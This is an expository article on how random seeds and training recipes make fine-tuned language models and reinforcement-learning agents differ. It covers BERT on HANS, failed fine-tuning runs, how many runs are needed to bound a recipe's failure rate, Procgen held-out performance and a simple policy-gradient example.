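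The shape of the loss surface shows which runs resemble one another, but researchers needed HANS to find out that one group ignores grammar. On a third task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, one run of 48 lay apart from the others and did better than they did on sentences from unfamiliar sources, so an outlier isn't necessarily a bad run. Researchers have to stress-test at least a few runs from each group before they can use the groups to predict behavior.

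The approach also depends on the pretrained model. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, and which did much better on the word-overlap pairs. Brown and colleagues found where good and bad runs differ, but they used HANS to pick those runs and did not test a way to detect the difference in a new run without it.

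In the most direct attempt at such detection, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 much smaller networks to label strings of parentheses (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*). In the training data, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses gave the same answers as checking that they nest properly. The two rules disagree on a string such as "())(", which has two of each but does not nest. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary strings. On strings where the rules disagree, the accuracy of networks that differed only in their seed could differ by more than 90 percentage points.

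Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that, on ordinary strings, pick out where nesting breaks down. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on strings where the rules give different answers. Of all the networks that followed the rule on those strings, 68 percent had such a head. In a second setting, where 79 networks turned English statements into questions, the corresponding figures were 76 and 85 percent. Disabling the heads sometimes made a network follow the nesting rule more closely, so a head can be a reliable marker of a rule without helping to carry it out.

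This is the clearest evidence that one can infer a run's rule from its behavior on familiar data. The inference worked because Li and colleagues knew the candidate rules and had hundreds of networks on which to check the marker. Even so, 18 of the one-layer networks followed a third rule on the unfamiliar strings, looking only at the first symbol. None of them did this on ordinary strings, where it would have produced many wrong answers. One-layer networks never have the telltale heads, so the check could not have distinguished these 18 from networks that count.

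Where a stress test exists, running it is simpler than comparing the models with each other. HANS takes one pass over 30,000 short sentence pairs per model, whereas comparing every pair of the 100 BERTs took 114 hours of GPU time. Looking inside the models would be more useful where nobody can collect the new conditions in advance, but then there is also nothing to label the groups with.

### Speech models in 2026

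These BERT results are now mostly of historical interest. The model is small by present standards, its classifier layer starts from random weights, and HANS was designed to make particular shortcuts fail. Any of these might have exaggerated the effect of the seed.

The random classifier layer is the most likely source of the differences between copies. When Juneja and colleagues trained that layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network, the separate groups largely disappeared. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports that recent studies finding strong off-distribution performance in fine-tuned models used no such layer and instead had the models answer by completing a text pattern. McCoy and colleagues varied the classifier's initial weights and the data order together, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

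Random starting weights cannot explain the differences between seeds in the speech recognition runs of Ginjala and colleagues, from September 2026. Their system feeds recorded speech through an encoder and a connecting module into a language model with 2 billion parameters, which writes the transcript. Fine-tuning adjusts the connecting module and a small set of added weights in the language model, both of which start from their values in the publicly released system. Across six seeds, word error rates spanned 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more natural test set than HANS, but only 0.04 points on familiar speech.

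Seeds vary more on Common Voice partly because it is harder, but most of the increase comes with the change of source. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.1 percent of the average error rate on the easy familiar speech, 4.7 percent on harder recordings from the same source and 18.6 percent on Common Voice. Ginjala and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter language model and three seeds, whose results spanned 0.06 points on familiar speech and 2.66 on Common Voice. Three runs usually span a narrower range than six runs, so this doesn't establish that larger models vary less.

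When Ginjala and colleagues retrained four of the seeds without dropout, 78 percent of the spread in the ethnicity gap remained, as did 92 to 96 percent of the spread in three other measures of unequal performance. Data order is therefore probably the main cause, and shuffling the same recordings is enough to change which speakers the system works poorly for. The evidence is not conclusive because they did not force the GPUs to do arithmetic in a fixed order, and because the experiment tested only gaps between groups of speakers, not the 8.57-point spread.

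Longer training did not help either. With three passes through the data instead of one, the seed's effect on the ethnicity gap grew by a factor of 1.2, while accuracy on familiar speech stayed the same. Increasing the clean speech from 100 to 460 hours also made the gap vary more between seeds. Only the 960-hour set, which added more varied recordings, reduced the seed's influence on most measures. This fits McCoy and colleagues' advice to broaden the training data, although Ginjala and colleagues could not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

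The speech study does not show what rules the six runs follow, or whether they fall into groups like the BERTs. The differences are also harder to locate in the network. When Ginjala and colleagues froze either the connecting module or the added weights and trained the other, at least 61 percent of the spread in the ethnicity gap remained.

Other recent fine-tuning experiments suggest that the seed affects some behaviors much more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Across three seeds, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than it had changed with any adjustment to the data or recipe, and the share of responses missing the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. Yet all three runs reasoned in Greek throughout, and their reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

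*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a similar split for harmful answers. Fine-tuning made the model more harmful with all five seeds for every combination of model and dataset. The direction of the change was therefore predictable from the recipe, but its size was less predictable. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored from 0.73 to 0.82 on the same harmfulness test, depending on the seed.

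## How often a fine-tuning run fails outright

All 100 copies of BERT in the previous section did well on ordinary test data, and their differences became clear only on HANS. Fine-tuning can also fail outright, producing a model that scores no better than always giving the most common answer. The ordinary test is enough to identify these runs, so researchers can count them.

### Failed runs of BERT

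Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the large version of BERT on four tasks. They varied only the order of the training data and the initial weights of the final layer, which holds 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. They ran every combination of 25 data orders and 25 sets of initial weights on each of three small datasets, and every combination of 15 of each on a larger one, for 2,100 runs in all.

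On the small datasets, some runs diverged partway through training and finished near the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. One of these datasets, RTE, has about 2,500 sentence pairs for the same type of task as MNLI, and its baseline is 53 percent. The RTE scores fell into two clusters, one near the baseline and one for the models that worked. The standard deviation of all the RTE scores was 6.9 points, compared with 0.28 points on the dataset with 67,000 examples.

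Neither the initial weights nor the data order determined a run's outcome alone. On RTE, the standard deviation was still 6.6 points among runs that shared their initial weights and 6.7 among runs that shared their data order, so fixing either one removes less than a tenth of the variance. However, one set of initial weights ranked first on two of the four tasks, second on another and third on the last. Once someone has tried a seed on one task, its result can therefore help a little in predicting how it will do on another.

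Failed runs can usually be identified early. On the small datasets, the ranking of runs partway through the first pass over the data closely matched their final ranking. Dodge and colleagues suggest starting many runs and stopping the bad ones. For a paraphrase task, with enough computation for 20 full runs, the best plan they found was to start 41 runs, train each for 30 percent of its full length, and finish only the best 11.

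### Why the runs failed

In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested and rejected two common explanations for failed runs, catastrophic forgetting and small datasets.

Catastrophic forgetting means that a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The failed runs had become worse at filling in missing words, the task on which Google pretrained BERT. But Mosbach and colleagues could often restore that skill by resetting about 10 of the 24 layers, those nearest the output, to their pretrained weights. The failed runs also hadn't learned anything new, since their training loss stayed near 0.69, or −ln(1/2), the loss from giving two possible answers even odds. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the failure caused the forgetting.

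In one experiment, researchers cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT on each with 25 seeds. Many more runs failed when training made the usual three passes through the smaller data. When training ran for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, one run failed on one dataset and none failed on the other two. Small datasets had seemed to cause failures because three passes through them amount to very few training steps.

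The failed runs had vanishing gradients. A gradient measures how the loss changes with each weight, and training uses it to adjust the weights. In a failed run, the gradients in the lower layers shrank to almost nothing, so those layers barely changed while the top layers changed a lot. In a successful run, the gradients were also small for about the first 70 steps, but then they grew, and by the end they were nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run.

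A shortcut in the original BERT training code made this more likely. The code used a version of Adam, a standard training algorithm that keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set each step. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects for their early bias by multiplying the step at time t by

√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

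BERT's version of Adam left out the bias-correction factor, and common software libraries copied the omission. The factor is about 0.15 at step 10 and 0.31 at step 100, so the uncorrected updates were 6.5 and 3.2 times too large. A standard RTE run lasts only about 470 steps, and even its last update is 1.6 times too large.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found the same problem independently in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*. When they fine-tuned BERT on RTE with 50 seeds and no correction, 48 percent of the runs scored below 55 percent, which is close to guessing. Restoring the correction greatly reduced the spread in scores. It made no difference on the full MNLI dataset, because the correction factor reaches 1 early in a long run. This may be why none of McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs, which used MNLI, failed outright.

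### What the remedy leaves behind

Mosbach and colleagues recommend using Adam with bias correction and a small learning rate (which scales the size of each update), and training for 20 passes over the data instead of three. The table compares this recipe with the standard one over 25 seeds. Scores are accuracy for RTE, a combined measure of precision and recall for MRPC, and the correlation between predictions and labels, times 100, for CoLA.

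| Task | Standard recipe: mean | Standard deviation | Revised recipe: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 84.0 | 3.9 | 90.3 | 0.8 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 45.6 | 25.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

The standard recipe's average on RTE is below the majority baseline, so most of its runs failed in the same way, which kept its standard deviation modest. A competing method averaged 65.3 with a standard deviation of 7.9, so a comparison of standard deviations alone would favor the standard recipe even though it almost never worked.

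Runs that train successfully also vary. Mosbach and colleagues compared 450 models fine-tuned on RTE with different seeds and settings, and found that models with almost the same training loss could differ noticeably in accuracy on held-out data. The RTE test has only 278 pairs, so sampling error could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points, and the 2.7 points that remain under the revised recipe may be partly due to it. Outright failures are an optimization problem with a known remedy. The remaining differences are more like those that HANS exposed among the BERTs, and training to a lower loss did not remove them.

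### Failure rates in 2026

The problem persists because many practitioners don't use the remedy. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned nine language models, from 110 million to 14.8 billion parameters, to detect made-up answers to questions. They trained each model on four sizes of training set and ran each of the 36 combinations 59 times, for 2,124 runs in all. They counted a run as failed if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and on made-up answers, was below 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

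RoBERTa-large trained on 2,000 examples failed in 12 of 59 runs, or about one in five, while most of its runs reached about 0.97. But each run lasted only 120 steps of eight examples, so it used fewer than half of the 2,000. The recipe also skipped warmup, the usual practice of starting with a small learning rate and raising it gradually. Given Mosbach and colleagues' advice, one would expect trouble with this recipe. The seed also determined which examples a run used, a source of variation absent from Dodge and colleagues' experiments. The one-in-five rate is therefore evidence about a common kind of hurried recipe, and a more careful one might fail much less often.

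Larger models can fail too: Mistral-7B, with 7.2 billion parameters, failed in 21 percent of runs on 100 examples. Under a second recipe, with a smaller learning rate, longer training, more trainable weights and a different prompt, it failed in 2 percent. Because all of these changed together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Qwen3-14B never failed under either recipe.

The failure rate depends on the data as well as the settings. BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on question-and-answer data, but when Choi and colleagues applied the procedure to dialogue data, it failed in 20 of 29 runs. They also shortened training from 120 steps to 75, which may have contributed. The median dialogue score was 0.68, so many of these runs narrowly missed the threshold rather than collapsing. Because the failure rate depends on the threshold, anyone forecasting it has to state which threshold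 they are using.

Training from scratch can also fail. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight small language models on the same text, varying only the initial weights and data order. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, ended between 19.0 and 19.7 for five of the models and at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5 for the other three.

In other cases the settings largely determine whether training collapses. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning, generating answers with a copy of the model that was refreshed only every S updates. Training tended to collapse when S times the learning rate exceeded a roughly constant threshold. Among the runs that collapsed, doubling the learning rate roughly halved the time to collapse. The thresholds differ between models and setups, but a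 developer could estimate them from a few trial runs and then forecast collapse from the settings.

People who reuse a recipe can rarely look up its failure rate. Choi and colleagues examined the model cards (public documentation) of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. None gave a failure rate, and only three reported results from more than one run. In a random sample of 200 of these models, 56 percent of the cards listed the seed, which was usually the software's default of 42.

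### Why averages mislead

The RoBERTa-large recipe's average score was 0.884, well above the threshold, but almost no run scored near 0.884. If the 47 working runs average 0.97, the 12 failed ones must average about 0.55, barely better than guessing. The standard deviation is then about 0.17, and a normal curve with this average and spread would put a quarter of all runs above 1.0, the maximum possible score. More runs would give a more precise average, but we would learn no more about failures from it.

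Choi and colleagues tested how well common summaries identify recipes that fail in at most one run in ten. For the last column, they judged each recipe from 29 of its runs and checked that judgment against the other 30.

| Approve a recipe when | Approved after 5 runs | Approved after 59 runs | Of these, failed in over 10% of runs | Approvals where over 10% of the other runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
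| The mean is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48% |
| The median is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48% |
| The mean minus two standard deviations is at least 0.70 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 4% |
| At most 10% of runs failed | 19 | 12 | 0 | 9% |
| The upper bound on the failure rate is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.6% |

Subtracting two standard deviations works fairly well with many runs, but more recipes pass after five runs than after 59. A recipe that fails one time in five has a 33 percent chance of producing five good runs in a row, and the standard deviation of those runs will be small. Only the last rule, which Choi and colleagues propose, requires stronger evidence when there are few runs.

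### Seeds against the usual error bar

Variation between runs also makes it harder to compare recipes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the August 2026 study of Greek reasoning, reports scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 across seeds, a range of 7.7 points. The researchers compared seeds only after comparing their training datasets, and the seed comparison invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

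The usual error bar for a test of 1,000 questions is about ±3.4 points, which covers only sampling error and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The three seeds had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points, but even the lower end exceeds 1.7.

With a standard deviation σ between seeds, the number of runs per recipe needed for a 90 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ is about

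n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

With σ = 4.4, the formula gives about 11 runs of each recipe to detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2. It assumes that scores follow a normal curve, but two runs scored near 76 and one near 69, which looks more like an occasional partial failure. The low run scored 35.6 on logic questions, compared with about 55 for the other two.

Averaging over many runs could still distinguish some recipes. Six runs trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, against 66.7 for nine runs that continued training on a mixture with ordinary conversation. Randomly reassigning the runs would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tries. However, the runs also used different versions of the training data. When the researchers compared only runs with the same version, the probability rose to 12.5 percent, so the effect is plausible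 but not established.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose each run of a recipe fails independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. After n runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs would be less than 5 percent. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

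| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 59 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,533 | 0.2%, or 1 in 512 |

If some runs fail, the upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. Choi and colleagues use 10 percent, which gives somewhat lower bounds. For 59 runs, they calculate a bound of 3.8 percent with no failures, 11 percent with three and 28.6 percent with 12. If a recipe fails in 5 percent of runs, developers need 128 runs to have an 80 percent chance of certifying that it fails in less than 10 percent. The calculation requires them to fix the number of runs in advance and count every run, including those they discard.

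The same formula tells an experimenter how many runs to plan in order to see a rare outcome at least once. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing something that happens once in 512 runs, like a behavior of maze agents in a later section, one needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/512) ≈ 1,532.3

which means 1,533 runs. With 512 runs, the chance is only 63 percent.

### When a developer can afford only one run

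Choi and colleagues completed 59 runs in about 7 minutes for BERT-base and 2.6 hours for Qwen3-14B, so the time needed is modest for small fine-tuning jobs. For a large model, a developer may have only one run, and from one success they can rule out only failure rates above 95 percent.

Unpredictable failures matter little when they are easy to detect, because the developer can test the model and retrain if it fails. If p is the failure rate, this takes 1/(1 − p) runs on average, or about 1.26 for the RoBERTa-large recipe. Failures are often detectable early in training, so the developer may not have to finish each failed run. The risk is greater when a service automatically trains a model for each customer, because it may not check every one.

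Testing a model can catch some failures, but an ordinary test would miss differences like those among the BERT models. A developer with one run therefore still has to stress-test that model.

A developer who runs a fine-tuning recipe once has a 0.2 percent chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in one run in 512. But if 1,533 developers each run the recipe once, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of them will see it.

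## Game and robot-simulation agents retrained with new seeds

Apart from the runs that failed outright, the fine-tuned language models in the last two sections mostly matched one another on familiar data. Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network as the policy, often differ widely even on the task they trained on, partly because their early actions determine what data they learn from later.

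### Ten identical runs, two different averages

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained two simulated robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a one-legged jumper called Hopper. One of their algorithms was TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy. They tuned its settings, ran the best version ten times with different seeds, and split the runs at random into two groups of five. They then averaged each group's learning curves, which plot return against training time.

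On HalfCheetah, the two average curves were clearly separated. The t statistic, the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, was −9.09, with a p-value of 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large when both groups come from the same distribution, as they did here. On Hopper, the same procedure gave t = 2.22 and p = 0.18, which is not significant.

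The HalfCheetah p-value of 0.16 percent probably understates how often chance would produce such a split. There are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most lopsided split would come up in 0.8 percent of random divisions. Islam and colleagues averaged the test over the whole of training, and neighboring points on a learning curve are closely related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent points.

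*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) repeats the figures and notes that published comparisons often rested on fewer than five runs, or on the best few of several. If someone had labeled one of the two groups of runs "new algorithm", they would have had a significant improvement to publish. Islam and colleagues also found that some published code included a search for the best seed.

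Henderson and colleagues found that returns also depend on the software implementation. They ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah, using the same network size and five seeds each. The average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. By the variance formula from the first section, the choice of implementation explains roughly two-thirds of the variance in these 15 scores. A forecaster who knows only that a developer used TRPO therefore doesn't know the full training recipe.

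### How many runs a comparison needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, ran a standard implementation of the DDPG algorithm on HalfCheetah with two groups of five seeds and compared the groups as if they were different algorithms. One group did significantly better, with p = 0.031 and a 95 percent interval for the difference of 259 to 1,564 points.

To measure how often statistical tests find a difference where none exists, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and compared the groups. The tests should have found a false difference 5 percent of the time. With five runs per group, the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, did so about 10 percent of the time. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, did so only slightly more than 5 percent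 of the time. Colas and colleagues suspect that the t-test exceeded 5 percent because the scores seemed to form two clusters instead of a normal curve.

Small samples also hide real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990, and a t-test found no significant difference. They calculated that the test would miss a true difference of this size 51 percent of the time with five runs per version and 19 percent with ten. When they ran ten of each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

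Choosing the number of runs this way requires knowing the standard deviation, which a handful of runs tends to underestimate. If the true difference is 0.9 standard deviations, a researcher needs 17 runs per algorithm for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. But the standard deviation estimated from a five-run pilot study can easily be 40 percent too low, and the same calculation then gives only seven runs. Colas and colleagues advise using at least 20 runs in the pilot.

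Few researchers have the computing power for that many runs on larger benchmarks. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, report that 3 to 10 runs are usual, and that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each game in a smaller benchmark, which has 26 Atari games with two to three hours of play each. They then drew smaller sets from these 100 runs to see what researchers with less computing power would have concluded.

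The usual summary was the median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues found that estimating this median reliably takes about 50 to 100 runs. Even between two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm, the medians could differ by 20 percent. One published ranking of two algorithms was probably in the wrong order.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. The interquartile mean makes comparisons steadier, but it can hide the failures counted in the previous section. The RoBERTa-large recipe failed in about one run in five, so every failure would be in the discarded lowest quarter, and the interquartile mean would be close to the score of a working run. They also recommend plotting the share of runs above each score, which keeps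 the failures visible.

### Variation within one trained agent

An agent with fixed weights can score differently from game to game, so differences between seeds may partly reflect too few test games. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games with three algorithms and ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 games.

The results differed between games. In Q\*bert, each agent trained with the A2C algorithm had two typical scores, one low and one high, and switched between them. The agents' average score of 2,425 was among the scores they got least often. In Space Invaders, the scores formed two clusters only when Clary and colleagues pooled the agents, because different seeds had produced agents of different quality.

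Playing more games with the trained agents is enough to describe performance on Q\*bert and takes little compute, but Space Invaders requires more training runs. Someone who tested each Q\*bert agent on only a few games could easily mistake an agent's own variability for an effect of its seed. Clary and colleagues report a standard error of 53.8 over 1,000 games, which implies that single-game scores have a standard deviation of about 1,700 points. An average over ten games would have a standard error of about 540, which is large enough to make ten equally good agents look unequal.

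The variance formula extends to cover this. If σ_run² is the variance between trained agents' true averages and σ_game² the variance between one agent's games, then scores based on k games per agent have variance

σ_run² + σ_game² / k

An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of the seed has to make k large enough for the second term to be small.

### Optimal training scores and unseen levels

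All of these scores come from the environments in which the agents trained, and an agent can do well there by memorizing them. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using simple program-generated mazes, called levels, in which an agent collects rewarding objects and avoids harmful ones. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of three kinds of maze and kept other levels for testing.

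Agents reached the optimal training reward in every case. Their reward on unseen levels rose with the number of training levels and fell with maze difficulty, and agents trained on 10 levels did badly in all three kinds of maze. To see how much an agent could memorize, Zhang and colleagues also reversed each object's reward at random, with a probability of up to one half. The reversals stayed fixed within each training level, so at a probability of one half the agents could learn nothing that would help on a new level. With few training levels, they still came close to the maximum training reward.

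Researchers often add randomness to a game, for instance by starting the agent in a random position or repeating some of its actions, so that a memorized sequence of moves will fail. Zhang and colleagues found that the added randomness did not reliably prevent or reveal memorization.

The differences in test reward came mainly from the number of levels and the type of maze, both part of the training recipe. Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the seed, so their result shows that training reward poorly predicts performance on new levels, but not that chance decides which agents generalize. A forecaster who knew how many levels an agent trained on could have predicted much of the outcome. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar pattern in CoinRun, a platform game. Agents overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still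 overfit noticeably with 16,000.

The training objective also affects how well agents generalize. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained agents on 200 levels of each of three games and measured how much worse they did on unseen levels, averaging over four seeds. Agents trained to collect the game's reward had gaps of 38.8 percent in a maze game, 27.5 percent in a jumping game and 13.1 percent in a mining game. Agents trained to visit as many different situations as possible had gaps of 1.7, 8.5 and 4.3 percent, measured on that objective instead of the game's reward.

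### Seed spread on Procgen's held-out levels

These three games belong to Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with levels generated by a program. Researchers typically train an agent on 200 levels and test it on other levels from the same generator. That makes the test in-distribution, closer to the held-out MNLI sentences than to HANS.

Keshari's September 2026 preprint, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, provides data for comparing the spread between seeds on training and held-out levels. It covers eight Procgen games and two network designs, a standard one and a multiscale one that combines image features of different sizes. Keshari trained each combination of game and design with three seeds using PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, and tested every agent for 384 episodes on each set of levels.

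Keshari gives averages and standard errors over the three seeds. Multiplying a standard error by √3 gives the standard deviation between runs. Keshari also gives the standard error of the gap, meaning a run's training return minus its held-out return, which makes it possible to work out how closely the two returns move together:

Var(gap) = Var(training) + Var(held-out) − 2 Cov(training, held-out)

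Solving for the covariance and dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. The table shows this calculation for six of the 16 game-network combinations.

| Game and network | Training mean | Training SD | Held-out mean | Held-out SD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot, multiscale | 18.85 | 3.3 | 19.47 | 3.6 | 0.99 |
| Miner, standard | 7.63 | 0.8 | 5.60 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
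| Bossfight, multiscale | 2.98 | 1.1 | 2.35 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Heist, standard | 3.91 | 0.7 | 2.45 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Bigfish, multiscale | 6.70 | 0.5 | 4.42 | 0.8 | −0.46 |
| Fruitbot, standard | 24.38 | 0.1 | 22.76 | 0.8 | −0.58 |

The spread was larger on held-out levels in only 7 of the 16 combinations. With only three runs, one standard deviation would have to be about six times the other to count as significantly larger, and only fruitbot with the standard network comes close. Keshari also trained 18 starpilot agents for longer, nine with each network. Their standard deviation was about 4.3 on training levels and 4.8 on held-out levels. The ResNet-50 copies, by contrast, varied far more on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones.

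One reason for the contrast is that these agents already differed a lot in training. The correlation between training and held-out returns exceeds 0.7 in 10 of the 16 combinations. With three seeds each, about four would exceed it if the returns were unrelated. In most of these games, then, a run that did well on its training levels also did well on new ones, and much of the spread on held-out levels comes from differences in general skill. A developer who retrains several times and keeps the best agent should expect most of its advantage to carry over to new levels from the same generator.

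Heist shows that a small spread between runs can be misleading. A completed level scores 10 points and a failed one scores 0, so with a success rate near 25 percent, the average over 384 games has a standard error of about 0.22. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2, no larger than this error, so the seeds had no measurable effect. But the agents did no better than random play, which scored 3.15 on the same levels. When Keshari trained 12 agents for longer, their average return rose to 6.94 on the training levels but stayed at 3.00 on held-out ones. The training recipe predicts performance on new levels well here because the agents do not learn to solve them.

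### The rule for picking actions

A policy trained with PPO assigns a probability to each of Procgen's 15 actions. At test time, an agent can sample from these probabilities or always take the most probable action. Keshari tested the same trained networks both ways.

In miner, the six agents (three seeds of each network) averaged 5.93 on held-out levels when they sampled their actions, which is 5.1 times the random-play score of 1.17. When they always took the top action, they averaged 0.60, and all six scored below random play. In fruitbot, always taking the top action instead raised the agents' average from 22.89 to 25.79, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other.

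Keshari suggests that some policies barely prefer one action over the others, so an agent that always takes the preferred action can get stuck repeating a failing move, whereas random choices would eventually free it. The experiments did not isolate this mechanism, but they are evidence against another explanation, that the top action can misrepresent a policy's preference because several of the 15 actions have identical effects in some games. For example, a policy that gives 20 percent to each of three equivalent left moves and 40 percent to a right move goes left most of the time, but its top action is right. When Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing, the miner agents still averaged only 0.47.

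The measured spread between seeds depends on whether agents sample their actions or always take the top one, so two experimenters testing identical networks could disagree about how much the seed matters. In CoinRun, the three agents with the multiscale network had a standard deviation of about 0.1 on held-out levels when they sampled and 1.0 when they took the top action. The 0.1 is partly luck, since an average over 384 games has a standard error of about 0.24 even for random play, but 1.0 is well beyond that. In miner, the standard network's spread shrank from 0.6 to 0.2 when agents took the top action, because every agent then scored close to zero.

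Researchers often don't state which rule their agents use to choose actions. Keshari examined the code of 12 earlier Procgen projects and found that 11 test on held-out levels. All 11 sample actions for agents of this type, and nine do so without explicitly choosing that rule at that point in the code. Six report a running average over games played during training, which mixes results from several versions of the policy and so doesn't describe any single agent.

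The test levels also add variation, because Procgen picks them at random unless the experimenter fixes them. When Keshari retested the longer-trained heist agents on three random sets of levels, the p-value for the difference in held-out return between the two networks ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

These agents were weakly trained, with 8 million steps instead of the usual 25 million. They averaged 0.19 on held-out levels, on a scale where 1 is the benchmark's reference maximum. The action-selection rule should matter less for agents with strong preferences among actions, and in starpilot, where those preferences were strongest, the difference was within noise. In heist, agents taking the top action still scored below random play on new levels after longer training.

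### The average and the agent someone deploys

Training with more seeds gives a more precise estimate of a recipe's average result, but a developer who trains and deploys one agent still gets a single draw from the full spread of results.

Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG with ten runs each. The better version led by an average of 1,633 points, and the standard deviations were 1,086 and 1,454. If scores follow a normal curve, a new run of the better version has about an 82 percent chance of beating a new run of the other. Training each version 1,000 times would reduce the standard error of the lead from 574 points to 57, but that chance would stay about the same because individual runs would still vary as much.

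Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring the probability that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. They applied this measure to Procgen algorithms whose inventors had claimed improvements over earlier ones, using ten runs per game. For many of the claimed improvements, the probability that the newer algorithm beat the older one was only 50 to 70 percent, and for one it was 40 to 50 percent. The measure ignores the size of the improvement, so an algorithm that is slightly better on every run would score 100 percent.

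Differences between trained agents can also be useful in deployment. Zisselman and colleagues trained several agents to collect reward and another to explore. On a new level, their system takes the action the reward-seeking agents agree on. When those agents disagree, it follows the exploring agent until they agree again. After training on 200 levels, the system solved 83 percent of unseen levels in Procgen's maze game, compared with 66 percent for the best earlier method. The method requires training several agents instead of one, and it relies on agreement as a sign that the agents are right, which fails if they have all learned the same mistake.

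## How equal rewards can train different policies

The game agents in the previous section differed mostly in how well they played. Two runs can also earn the same return throughout training and still learn different policies, because several policies may earn the maximum reward. A small example shows how training can turn a slight initial preference for one of these policies into an almost exclusive one.

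### Two actions that pay the same

An agent repeatedly picks one of three actions. A and B pay 1, and C pays 0. The agent keeps a score, called a logit and written θ, for each action, and picks action i with the softmax probability

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Z, where Z = exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B) + exp(θ_C)

Its average return is J = p_A + p_B, which equals 1 − p_C. Policy-gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on J. For an action with reward r_i, this works out as

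dθ_i/dt = p_i × (r_i − J)

The second factor is the action's advantage, which is how much its reward exceeds the current average. For A and B the advantage is 1 − J = p_C, so θ_A rises at the rate p_A p_C and θ_B at the rate p_B p_C. θ therefore rises faster for whichever of the two actions is more likely, which makes that action even more likely.

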